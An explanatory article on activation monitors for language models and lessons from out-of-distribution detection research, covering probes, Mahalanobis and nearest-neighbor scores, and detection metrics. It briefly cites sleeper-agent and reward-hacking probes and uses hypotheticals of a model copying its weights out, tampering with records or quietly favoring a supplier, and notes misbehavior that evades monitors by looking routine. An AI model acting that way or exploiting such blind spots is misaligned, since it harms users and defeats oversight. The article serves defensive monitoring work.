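# What out-of-distribution detection research teaches about activation-based misbehavior monitors

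## Activation monitors and out-of-distribution detection

An activation monitor is software that reads a large language model's internal states while the model runs and raises an alarm when those states suggest misbehavior. The misbehavior can start with a user who wants help with a cyberattack, or with the model, which may cheat on a task or act on a goal its developers never intended. Most activation monitors are small classifiers trained on labeled examples. A rarer kind has no trained classifier and scores each new internal state by its distance from stored examples. It uses methods from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a branch of machine learning that developed around image classifiers.

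### How a monitor reads activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Most monitors take activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which each block of the network adds its output. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) calls this the standard site for probing. The model usually needs one pass through the layers, called a forward pass, to process the prompt and another for every token it writes.

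*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for Reflection AI's model Beam that takes 5,120 numbers per token from a single layer. The median conversation in the paper's data has about 19,000 tokens, which amounts to nearly 100 million numbers.

Engineers extract the vectors with a hook, a small function that runs whenever a given layer finishes and copies its output. They also choose which token positions to record, such as the last token of the prompt or every token the model generates. This is simple on a researcher's own machine but harder in a commercial service. A serving engine such as vLLM combines many users' requests into one forward pass and rearranges them at every step, so the monitoring software has to work out which row of numbers belongs to which user. Khatri also warns that in vLLM's version of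 the Llama models, the obvious hook returns the output of one sub-block instead of the residual stream. If a monitor's stored examples came from one and its new inputs from the other, the distances between them would be meaningless.

A monitor can run inline, so that generation waits for its result, or alongside the model on a separate queue. An inline monitor can stop a response, though vLLM usually outputs at least one more token first. A monitor on a queue does not delay the response, but it can only report what it detects.

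The main alternative to an activation monitor is a second language model that reads the text. A guard model, such as the well-known Llama Guard, is a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. It works with any model, including one that can be reached only over the internet, but it needs its own forward passes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. An activation monitor uses numbers the model has already computed, so the only extra computation is the scoring. The paper's best monitors performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic,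 found that a linear classifier on activations matched a separate text classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with virtually no added computation.

Even a monitor that needs little computation adds some overhead. With 64 people using Beam at once and the monitor sharing a graphics processor with the model, Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% drop in output, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the monitor to its own processor cut the loss to 0.6%, but required a fifth processor in addition to the four that served the model.

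### Probes and reference-based monitors

A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, averages the activations over all tokens, multiplies each of the d numbers in the average by a learned weight, and adds up the results plus a learned constant. The score is w · x̄ + b, where x̄ is the average activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The probe raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Training finds the w and b that best separate examples labeled harmful from those labeled benign. More elaborate probes replace the average with a method that can detect a short harmful passage in a long conversation. The probe for Beam carries a memory from token to token and has about 350,000 trainable parameters.

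The labels need not show the exact misbehavior the probe is meant to catch. In 2024, Anthropic's Alignment Science team built linear probes for "sleeper agents", models trained to pursue a dangerous hidden goal once a trigger appears in the input. The team built the probes from pairs of generic contrasting statements that mentioned neither the trigger nor the dangerous behavior. The probes predicted when the models would act on the hidden goal, with scores above 99% on AUROC, a measure of ranking explained below. This method still requires someone to choose the two sides of the contrast.

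A reference-based monitor scores a new activation by comparing it with a reference set of stored activations. If the set holds only activations from acceptable behavior, the result is a novelty score, which rises as the input looks less like the set. Such a monitor needs no examples of misbehavior, which makes it attractive for safety work, where the most worrying behavior may be of a kind that no one has yet recorded.

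Two distances recur in this work. Nearest-neighbor (kNN) distance is the distance from a new activation to its k-th closest example in a stored reference set. It is nonparametric, meaning that it assumes no particular shape for the data. Mahalanobis distance is parametric. It fits a Gaussian, the multidimensional bell curve, to the reference activations and measures how far a new activation lies from the mean, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. After the fit, it needs only the mean and covariances, not the examples. People often group the two methods together because neither trains a classifier of good and bad behavior. Both depend on the reference set, so the same activation can get a different score with a different set.

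### Monitors in use in 2026

Kramár and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Google has put probes against cyberattack misuse into the public versions of Gemini. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic both run cascades, in which a probe checks every input and a language model that needs more compute checks only some of them. In Google's experiments, the best balance came from sending the language model about 8% of inputs, those with probe scores that were neither clearly high nor clearly low.

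OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring of its own models, beneath a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, which is when a model collects the reward for a task by cheating. Its report *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating.

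All of these are probes. In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues compared seven representative systems, including their own and ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all seven had learned from labels on tokens, passages, turns or whole conversations. Alfano and colleagues also wrote that problems with accuracy, locating the harm and overhead keep even probes from being widely adopted. The evidence from deployment is therefore nearly all about probes, and much of it concerns misuse by users. It establishes that activations carry usable information and that reading them at scale is practical, but not that distance from a reference set can extract that information. The longest record on that question comes from work on images.

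### Out-of-distribution detection

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label a picture of an airplane as a cat or a dog, perhaps with high confidence, because those are its only two possible outputs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to flag such inputs before anyone relies on the label.

The statistical study of outliers is much older than neural networks. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that appears to "deviate markedly" from the others, and notes that "markedly" is vague. The deep-learning version dates from about 2016. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple baseline that year, which treats an image as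 suspect when the classifier's highest class probability is low. Other researchers turned from the classifier's outputs to its features, the activations of its second-to-last layer, which is how Mahalanobis distance entered the field in 2018.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the reference data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Both labels therefore depend on the choice of reference data. A legal question in French is OOD relative to a set of English programming requests, but ordinary relative to a week of traffic at a public chatbot.

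Salehi and colleagues also distinguish OOD detection from related tasks such as novelty detection and anomaly detection. Novelty detection treats all the training data as a single normal class and assumes that the data are clean. Anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal samples hidden among the normal ones. A monitor that uses unfiltered user traffic as its reference set is doing anomaly detection, whatever its builders call it.

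Researchers distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. Covariate shift changes the surface form of an input without changing its correct label, as when a photograph becomes a cartoon or handwriting becomes type. Semantic shift introduces a new kind of content, such as an airplane among cats and dogs. For a language model, the same programming question asked in German or in an unfamiliar chat format would be a covariate shift. A request to write a computer worm would be a semantic shift if the service's reference traffic contained no such requests. A safety monitor should flag the worm request but not the German question. However, a distance-based monitor produces a single number, which either kind of shift can raise.

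Semantic shifts also differ in size. Near OOD inputs resemble the reference data in some respect, while far OOD inputs are plainly different. Near OOD inputs can be hard to detect. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance on its features to pick out pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the classifier had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs and gave them overlapping features. Misuse of a language model often resembles this near case. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test partly because harmful requests closely resemble the common and valuable requests of people defending their systems.

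### Measuring a detector

Suppose a monitor is tested on 20 benign and 20 harmful conversations and scores each from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more suspicious.

| Score | Benign conversations | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 |

The monitor flags a conversation when its score reaches the threshold. With the threshold at 4, it flags 12 of the 20 harmful conversations, a recall of 60%, and one of the 20 benign ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. Lowering the threshold to 3 raises recall to 90% and the FPR to 25%.

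AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. Here the 20 harmful and 20 benign conversations form 400 pairs. The harmful conversation scores higher in 357 of them, counting each tie as half a pair, so the AUROC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the monitor tends to score benign conversations higher than harmful ones.

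The "FPR at 95%" that many papers report has two meanings. Papers on image classifiers often count the in-distribution inputs as the positives. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of those, and report the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. In the table, a threshold of 4 accepts 19 of the 20 benign conversations and 8 of the 20 harmful ones, so the figure is 40%, a rate of missed harm. Safety papers usually count the harmful inputs as the positives. For the same monitor to catch 95% of those (19 of 20), the threshold must drop to 2, where it also flags 10 of the 20 benign conversations. The figure is then 50%, a rate of false alarms. A reader who takes a number from an image paper therefore has to check which rate it is. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided that the score changes direction along with the labels.

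AUROC has its own weakness because it gives weight to thresholds no one would use, such as one that interrupts a quarter of legitimate users. On a set of 1,000 harmful and 750 benign cybersecurity requests, Alfano and colleagues found that their probe had a slightly higher AUROC than three language models prompted as classifiers, 0.962 against 0.948 to 0.957. When they counted only the region where the FPR stays below 10%, all three language models scored slightly higher than the probe. For a monitor that runs on ordinary traffic, recall at a low fixed FPR is more useful than AUROC.

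A monitor's false positive rate also depends on whether one counts sessions or passages. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of benign sessions in a validation set. On new data, it flagged 5.4% of benign sessions and caught 93.1% of harmful passages, but it also flagged 10.8% of passages labeled benign. Most of the difference came from passages labeled benign inside harmful sessions, which were flagged at a rate of 21%, compared with 0.8% in sessions that were benign throughout. When the researchers read the flagged passages from the harmful sessions, many seemed to contain harm that had not been labeled.

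## Deciding whether to flag novelty or known misbehavior

A known-bad detector, such as a probe trained on labeled attacks, gives a high score to inputs that resemble previously recorded misbehavior. It agrees with a novelty score on much of a service's traffic. Where the two differ, each makes errors that the other would avoid, so the monitor's builder has to decide which errors are acceptable for the service.

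### Four kinds of input

A company's accountants might use a language model for invoices and short scripts, with a monitor whose reference set is a month of checked, acceptable conversations. An input can be familiar or novel relative to that set, and either kind can be benign or bad.

| Case | Example | Novelty score | Known-bad detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, benign | A script that totals a column | Low, correctly | Low, correctly |
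| Familiar, bad | The same script, which also alters one entry | Low, a miss | High if the labels cover such tampering |
| Novel, benign | An invoice question in Swahili | High, a false alarm | Usually low |
| Novel, bad | The model tries to copy its own weights to an outside server | High, correctly | High only if the detector generalizes this far from its labels |

"Familiar" here means that the activations the monitor compares are close to those in the reference set. If the model represents the tampering strongly at the chosen layer, the altered script may look unfamiliar. If it represents the tampering only weakly, the thousands of other activation values that describe an ordinary accounting script will outweigh it.

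Some behavior is bad only in certain contexts. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this a contextual anomaly and gives the example of an Apple share priced at one dollar, which might have been normal before 1997 but not in 2021. Similarly, a command that deletes a folder is routine during a cleanup but alarming when the user asked for a summary. A monitor that pools all its reference examples can distinguish these cases only if the activations encode the context.

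Novel but harmless inputs cause false alarms. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) counts these false alarms with a test set of safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili.

Neither kind of monitor is likely to catch misbehavior that looks routine and that no one has labeled. If the accounting model began to favor one supplier in its advice, its conversations would still resemble the reference set, and a probe trained on cyberattacks would be unlikely to flag them.

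### The likelihood ratio

Statistics has an exact answer to the question of which inputs to flag first. Write p_safe(x) for the probability of an activation x under acceptable behavior and p_bad(x) for its probability under misbehavior. The best ranking uses their ratio:

Λ(x) = p_bad(x) / p_safe(x)

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging the inputs with the largest ratio gives the highest possible recall for a given false positive rate. Flagging a region of activations catches the bad inputs there but also flags the safe ones, and the false positive rate limits how many safe inputs can be flagged. Recall is therefore highest when the monitor flags the regions with the most bad inputs for each safe one.

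A novelty score uses only p_safe. The loss can be large, as an example with three regions of equal size shows.

| Region | Share of safe inputs | Share of bad inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| B | 9% | 89% | 9.9 |
| C | 1% | 1% | 1 |

Suppose the service can accept a false positive rate of 1%. A novelty score flags region C, where safe inputs are rarest. This reaches the 1% limit and catches 1% of the bad inputs, no better than flagging inputs at random. A monitor that uses the likelihood ratio flags inputs in region B instead. Flagging all of B would produce a false positive rate of 9%, so the monitor flags one in nine inputs there and catches about 9.9% of all bad inputs.

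The difference almost disappears at a looser threshold. With a budget of 10%, both rules flag B and C and catch 90%. The two rules also have similar AUROCs in this example, 0.896 for the novelty score and 0.904 for the ratio, even though the ratio catches ten times as much at the threshold the service would use.

A probe can approximate the ratio without estimating either probability separately. If a share π of inputs is bad, an input with ratio Λ is bad with probability πΛ / (πΛ + 1 − π), which rises with Λ. A classifier that learns this probability from labeled examples therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio. Changing π changes how likely a flagged input is to be bad, but not the ranking. If one input in a thousand is bad, an input from region B has only about a 1% chance of being bad, even though its ratio is 9.9.

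### What a novelty score assumes

Ranking by novelty is optimal when bad behavior is spread evenly over all possible activations, because p_bad is then constant and the ratio is largest where p_safe is smallest. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) proves a formal version of this result. If a test point comes either from the distribution of normal data or from a uniform distribution over the whole space, the most powerful test flags the points where the density of normal data is lowest.

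If the bad inputs in the three-region example were spread evenly across the regions, flagging C would catch 33% of them, with the same 1% of false alarms.

Ruff and colleagues point out in their review that two older novelty methods, kernel density estimation and the one-class support vector machine, make this assumption implicitly. They call it an uninformative prior, a default for someone who knows nothing about the anomalies, and add that a method can detect more with a more informed assumption, if that assumption is accurate. Nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis distance rely on much the same idea, because the distance to the k-th neighbor grows where reference examples are sparser, and a Gaussian's density falls as Mahalanobis distance rises.

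The assumption that misbehavior is spread evenly over activation space is implausible for a language model. Misbehavior comes from the same network as good behavior, usually in the same language and often on the same task. If it were spread evenly over a space of several thousand dimensions, nearly all of it would lie far from any activation the model ever computes.

"Evenly" also depends on how one measures the space. If an engineer rescales the activations so that region A takes up a hundred times as much volume, its 90% of safe inputs become 0.9% per unit of volume, less than the 1% in region C. A density score would then flag the most ordinary traffic first. The likelihood ratio stays the same because rescaling changes p_bad and p_safe by the same factor.

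Even knowing p_safe perfectly does not determine what a monitor should flag. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that any probability density has infinitely many regions containing 95% of its probability. On a standard bell curve, one such region runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and another includes everything below about 1.64. A monitor based on the first region flags both very low and very high values, while one based on the second flags only high values.

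Li and colleagues construct a test case for this. The normal data follow a bell curve centered on 0, the anomalies follow one centered on 2, and the detector scores each value by its improbability under a bell curve whose center the builder chooses. Centering it on 0 fits the normal data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the center toward minus infinity makes the fit ever worse but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the score then increases steadily with the value and no longer flags low values, where there are almost no anomalies. The builder would have to know where the anomalies lie to make that choice.

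The level of detail a model learns also matters. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is would typically rate any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat, which is useless for detecting other animals. A monitor for the accounting service could similarly rate harmless scripts as unusual if its reference set held many rare kinds of them.

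### Distance in learned features

So far we have assumed that p_safe is known. A real detector relies on whatever features a network happened to learn, which introduces further errors. Li and colleagues argue that a feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, rather than whether the input came from a different distribution. The two answers differ when the network never learned the features that distinguish the distributions, or learned them among many irrelevant ones.

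The classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks labeled those three classes with 95% accuracy, but its AUROC for dogs was 0.537 because it lacked features that separate dogs from cats. Nothing in its training had rewarded it for learning them.

Li and colleagues measured how much of the error in larger systems has this cause, using four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their OOD data were pictures of other objects, textures, and plants and animals. For each combination of classifier and OOD dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labeled features from both the ID and the OOD images, and tested it on new examples. Ordinary OOD detectors don't have these labels. On the harder datasets even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups, and the researchers treat its remaining error as irreducible. That is a little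 too strong, since a curved boundary might do better than the oracle's flat one, but the oracle's accuracy is a reasonable estimate of how well the features distinguish the two groups.

The other error comes from irrelevant features. Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in which the features vary, including those unrelated to the difference between ID and OOD inputs. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

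A builder could not count on that gain, because the researchers needed the OOD data to choose the directions. Directions chosen for one kind of OOD data also did not carry over to another. The 32 directions that helped detect unfamiliar objects worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. Variants of Mahalanobis distance that try to discount irrelevant directions using only ID data brought little or no improvement on the vision transformers.

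Larger networks reduce both errors, but slowly. Li and colleagues also tested a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data. With the unfamiliar objects, indistinguishable features still caused more than 5% error, and the best available method still performed far worse than the oracle.

Scores that use a classifier's outputs have a different problem. They measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and an ordinary photograph of several objects can raise that uncertainty. Li and colleagues tried to separate such photographs from images of unfamiliar objects and got an AUROC of only around 0.6. They also tested a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the model's usual sentence pairs, four output-based scores also accepted at least 95% of pairs taken from image captions.

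Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and some of it applies to activation monitors better than the rest. A large language model learns far more distinctions than a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks, and probes have successfully detected cyber misuse, so at least some kinds of harm can be detected from its activations. Irrelevant features are therefore likely to be a bigger problem than missing ones, because an activation also encodes the topic, language, format and length of a conversation. A probe learns which of these to ignore from labeled examples, but a distance is computed without those labels.

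### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

A monitor might detect every OOD input and still perform poorly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) studied runtime monitors, which watch a neural network in use and reject outputs that may be unsafe. They argue that such a monitor should be judged by whether it rejects the network's wrong answers and accepts its right ones, and that whether an input came from the training distribution is only a proxy for whether the answer is right.

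They tested how good a stand-in it is by simulating a perfect OOD detector. They knew which images were OOD, so they rejected all of those and accepted the rest. They ran 54 tests, using three image datasets, nine OOD sets for each dataset, and two network designs. A third of the OOD sets contained new classes, a third contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and a third contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail.

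In the tests with new classes, the perfect detector's median recall for the network's errors was below 93%, so in most of these tests it missed more than 7% of them. Every error it missed was on an image from the familiar distribution. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were distorted or attacked.

It also rejected many correct answers on distorted and attacked images. In one example, a network lost about 13% of its accuracy on brightened images but still classified more than 80% of them correctly, so rejecting them all as OOD would have discarded mostly correct answers.

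Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, including Mahalanobis distance and the energy score, and found that the ranking depended on whether the monitors were meant to detect the network's errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features, had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD inputs. A builder who wanted to catch errors but chose among these monitors by their OOD results could have picked the wrong one.

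In another experiment, they removed the training images that the network had misclassified before fitting Outside-the-Box. Average recall for errors rose from 75% to 77%, while average precision (the share of alarms that were correct) stayed at 68%. The improvement is small, but it follows from the same principle that examples of failure should not help define what counts as normal.

For a language model, the equivalent of a wrong answer is an act of misbehavior. In one respect, the comparison with image classifiers overstates the value of flagging novelty. An image classifier is certain to be wrong about a new class, so every alarm on one is justified, but a language model can answer an unfamiliar question well. A test that counts every flagged unfamiliar conversation as a success would therefore give the monitor credit for interrupting legitimate users.

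### When there are no labels

One argument for flagging novelty is that the likelihood ratio requires knowing p_bad. Ruff and colleagues observe in their review that labeled anomalies often do not exist, and that those available rarely cover everything that could be anomalous.

Suppose that, in the three-region example, a new form of misbehavior appears and all of it falls in region C. A detector built on the old bad examples still uses its 1% budget in region B and catches none of the new misbehavior. The novelty score, which did badly before, flags region C and catches all of it.

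Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) take this argument furthest in *Trust The Typical*. They argue that harmful prompts must depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses, so a description of safe text should be enough to detect them. Their system learned from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It converts each prompt into vectors with three text-embedding models, compares the vectors with their neighbors among the safe examples, and fits a boundary around the results.

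On six collections of toxic or hateful text, one version of the system reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval collection, it raised false alarms on 2% of safe prompts, compared with 52% for the best competing filter. The AUROC fell to 0.81 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and to 0.58 on XSTest, which includes safe and unsafe prompts in similar wording.

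The design of the tests probably explains much of this pattern. The safe examples came from collections of instructions to an assistant, and the harmful ones from other datasets. An insulting social media post differs from an instruction in much more than its harmfulness, so a detector can do well by recognizing the type of text. That clue is missing when a harmful request is phrased as an ordinary instruction. Ganguly and colleagues show that flagging novelty can work without examples of harm when harm looks different from normal use. Their weaker results are evidence against assuming that it always does. Their system also does not read the monitored model's activations, so the results don't show how well distance would work on activations.

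A classifier can sometimes work without labels for the exact misbehavior. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) treated one class of photographs as normal and compared methods for detecting other classes. They trained an ordinary classifier to separate the normal class from random images that included none of the classes used as anomalies in the test. With only 64 random images, the classifier beat the best earlier result, an average AUROC of 0.857. With all of them, it reached 0.977.

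Training on even a single outside class could be enough to detect others. A network trained to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting other things that were not cars. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes are a similar case in language models. Anthropic built them from generic contrasting statements whose labels did not refer to the behavior that the probes later predicted.

Li and colleagues found a limit to this approach. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" that used cups and skyscrapers as examples. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Such examples help most when unforeseen cases resemble them more than the normal data, and a builder can't check that in advance.

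The result may also depend on the kind of data. With photographs, blurring the outside images quickly removed much of the benefit. With handwritten digits, a method that drew a compact boundary around the normal class did better than an ordinary classifier. The paper's explanation is that photographs contain informative detail at many scales, so a few examples teach a network a great deal. The paper did not test text or language model activations.

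### Choosing between them

A known-bad detector is the reasonable choice when developers can name the misbehavior and collect or write examples of it. It is most useful when the misbehavior resembles legitimate use, as cyberattack requests resemble requests from defenders. Labeled examples then train the monitor to use the few features that separate the two, whereas a distance-based novelty score would combine those features with all the others. The examples need not cover every variant of the misbehavior, but they should include benign cases that look suspicious, or the detector may learn to flag the topic instead of the harm.

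Flagging novelty makes more sense when the monitored system has a narrow, stable use and the reference set is clean. An agent that processes invoices in a fixed format rarely needs to do anything unfamiliar, so a large share of its anomalies may deserve attention. A public chatbot, by contrast, receives unfamiliar requests all day. At 100,000 benign conversations a day, a 1% false positive rate produces 1,000 false alarms, and the rate will rise whenever users find a new harmless use for the chatbot.

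When an unusual conversation raises an alarm, blocking it punishes the user for being unusual. Sending it to a reviewer takes only the reviewer's time and may reveal the first example of a kind of misbehavior that no one had thought to label. That example can then help train a detector for known misbehavior, while harmless anomalies can be added to the reference set so that they stop raising alarms.

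## Computing Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbor and energy scores

A monitor that flags novelty needs a score for how much an activation differs from the reference set. The usual candidates are Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbor distance and the energy score. The two distances work on any activation, but the energy score requires a classifier's output, which limits its use in a monitor.

### Mahalanobis distance

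Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the reference data vary in each direction, so it can rank two points in the opposite order from ordinary (Euclidean) distance.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, which are uncorrelated in the reference set. Both have a mean of 0 there, and their variances are 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5.

- The point (3, 0) has distance √(3²/4 + 0²/0.25) = 1.5.
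- The point (0, 1.5) has distance √(0²/4 + 1.5²/0.25) = 3.

The first point is twice as far from the mean in plain distance, but only half as far in Mahalanobis distance.

Real activations have correlated numbers, so the calculation needs the covariance matrix Σ, a table of d rows and d columns that records how each pair of numbers varies together. With μ for the mean, the squared distance is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

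Σ⁻¹ performs the same division as in the example, but along rotated axes on which the data are uncorrelated. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along those axes and y₁, …, y_d are the coordinates of x − μ along them, then D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d. Many papers leave out the square root, which does not change the ranking.

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee et al. (2018) adapted the Mahalanobis distance to image classifiers. They ran the training images through the network, collected the features and computed a mean μ_c for each class. They then subtracted each image's class mean from its features and used all the differences to compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by every class. The score of a new image with features x is its distance to the nearest class mean, the smallest value of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c) over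 all classes c.

The classes share a covariance because this gives the Gaussian model the same form as the classifier's own output. The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian, with different means but the same Σ, the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears in the log density of every class and cancels in any comparison between them. For class c this leaves μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant, which has the same form as a logit. Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. This doesn't strictly follow, because a softmax classifier can also work well on features with another distribution.

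Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on photographs of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the basic score caught 54.5% of the house numbers, while an existing method called ODIN caught 86.6%. Two additions raised the basic score's detection rate to 96.4%. The first shifts each image slightly in the direction that lowers its distance, which separated the two groups further in these experiments. The second combines the distances from all layers, with weights from a small classifier trained on validation examples. Both are hard to use in a text monitor without labels, because text consists of discrete tokens that a program cannot shift slightly, and fitting the weights requires examples of what the monitor should flag.

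#### The one-class form

The acceptable conversations in a monitor's reference set usually have no class labels, so the simplest version of the distance uses one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole set. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call this the marginal Mahalanobis distance. On the same test with house numbers, the marginal and class-based distances both had an AUROC of 0.939, so using class labels did not improve detection.

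To find out why, they split the network's 512 features into the 9 directions with the most variance and the 503 with the least. The 9 classified the photographs with 94.1% accuracy, as good as using all 512, while the 503 reached 20.5%. But the 503 were better for detecting house numbers, giving the class-based distance an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.881 for the 9. Unfamiliar images moved the features in directions where familiar images hardly vary, and dividing by the small variance in those directions turned the movements into large distances.

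That sensitivity is a problem when small variances are estimated badly, and they are hard to estimate well. A set of n activations has at most n − 1 directions of variation around its mean. The monitor for Beam uses activations of 5,120 numbers each, so with 1,000 reference conversations, at least 4,121 directions would show no variation. Σ would then have no inverse, and the formula would divide by zero. Even when the examples somewhat outnumber the dimensions, the smallest variances tend to be underestimated. If the estimate for a direction is a quarter of the true variance, that direction counts four times as much as it should.

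The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance toward a simpler matrix, for instance by adding a small constant to every variance. Another is to decide which directions matter and keep only those. Both choices affect how strongly the score responds to rare directions, so a builder should record them along with the mean and the matrix.

The mean is also an estimate. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (Lee and Kang, 2026) resampled the reference sets of image models 200 times and measured how much each score moved. The score was based mainly on the plain distance to the nearest class mean. When that term dominates, the standard deviation of the score is about σ/√n, where σ is the class's spread in the direction of the new input and n is its number of reference examples. In five tests on four image datasets, the paper's full formula accounted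 for 82% to 97% of the variation in the measured values.

With σ = 2 and n = 400, for example, the score would typically move by 0.1. An input that scores 0.2 above the threshold would have about a 2% chance of scoring below it with another reference set of the same size. Halving the movement requires four times as many examples. Mahalanobis distance has additional uncertainty because the covariance is also estimated.

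Computing the Mahalanobis distance takes little work. For activations of 5,120 numbers, the inverse covariance matrix has about 26 million entries, or roughly 105 megabytes at four bytes each, and each score takes about 26 million multiplications. A language model with 10 billion parameters does around 10 billion multiplications per token, so scoring every token would add well under 1% to the model's computation.

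### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Dividing by small variances helped with house numbers, which look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10, but it can hurt detection when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the reference data. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) used CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, as the reference data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The OOD images were clearly farther away in the 120 directions with the most variance, but the two groups had similar distances in all the others. Because the score adds up every direction, the uninformative ones outweighed the rest, and the AUROC was 0.750.

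Their remedy is to compute a second distance D₀² from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without class labels, and to subtract it:

RMD_c(x) = D_c²(x) − D₀²(x)

The Mahalanobis score is the smallest value over all classes. Suppose two equally large classes have means of −4 and 4 on one axis, with a variance of 1 around each mean. On a second axis, both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance over all the data is then 17 on the first axis and 1 on the second.

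| Input | Distance to nearest class (squared) | Distance to pooled data (squared) | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0.9 + 9 = 9.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 16 + 0 = 16 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 16 |
| (0, 3) | 16 + 9 = 25 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 16 |

An unusual value on the second axis adds 9 to both distances, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Only the first axis, which separates the classes, affects the relative score. In the CIFAR-100 test, the subtraction raised the AUROC to 0.811.

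The difference between the two squared distances is also a log-likelihood ratio, up to scale and a constant, because the log of a Gaussian density is −D²/2 plus a constant. It compares how probable x is under one class with how probable it is under the pooled data. The best possible ranking would use the ratio of x's likelihood under bad behavior to its likelihood under safe behavior, but neither Gaussian describes bad behavior. Subtracting the distances keeps the score from rising merely because an input is unusual in a way unrelated to the classes. If those unusual features are signs of misbehavior, the subtraction removes useful evidence.

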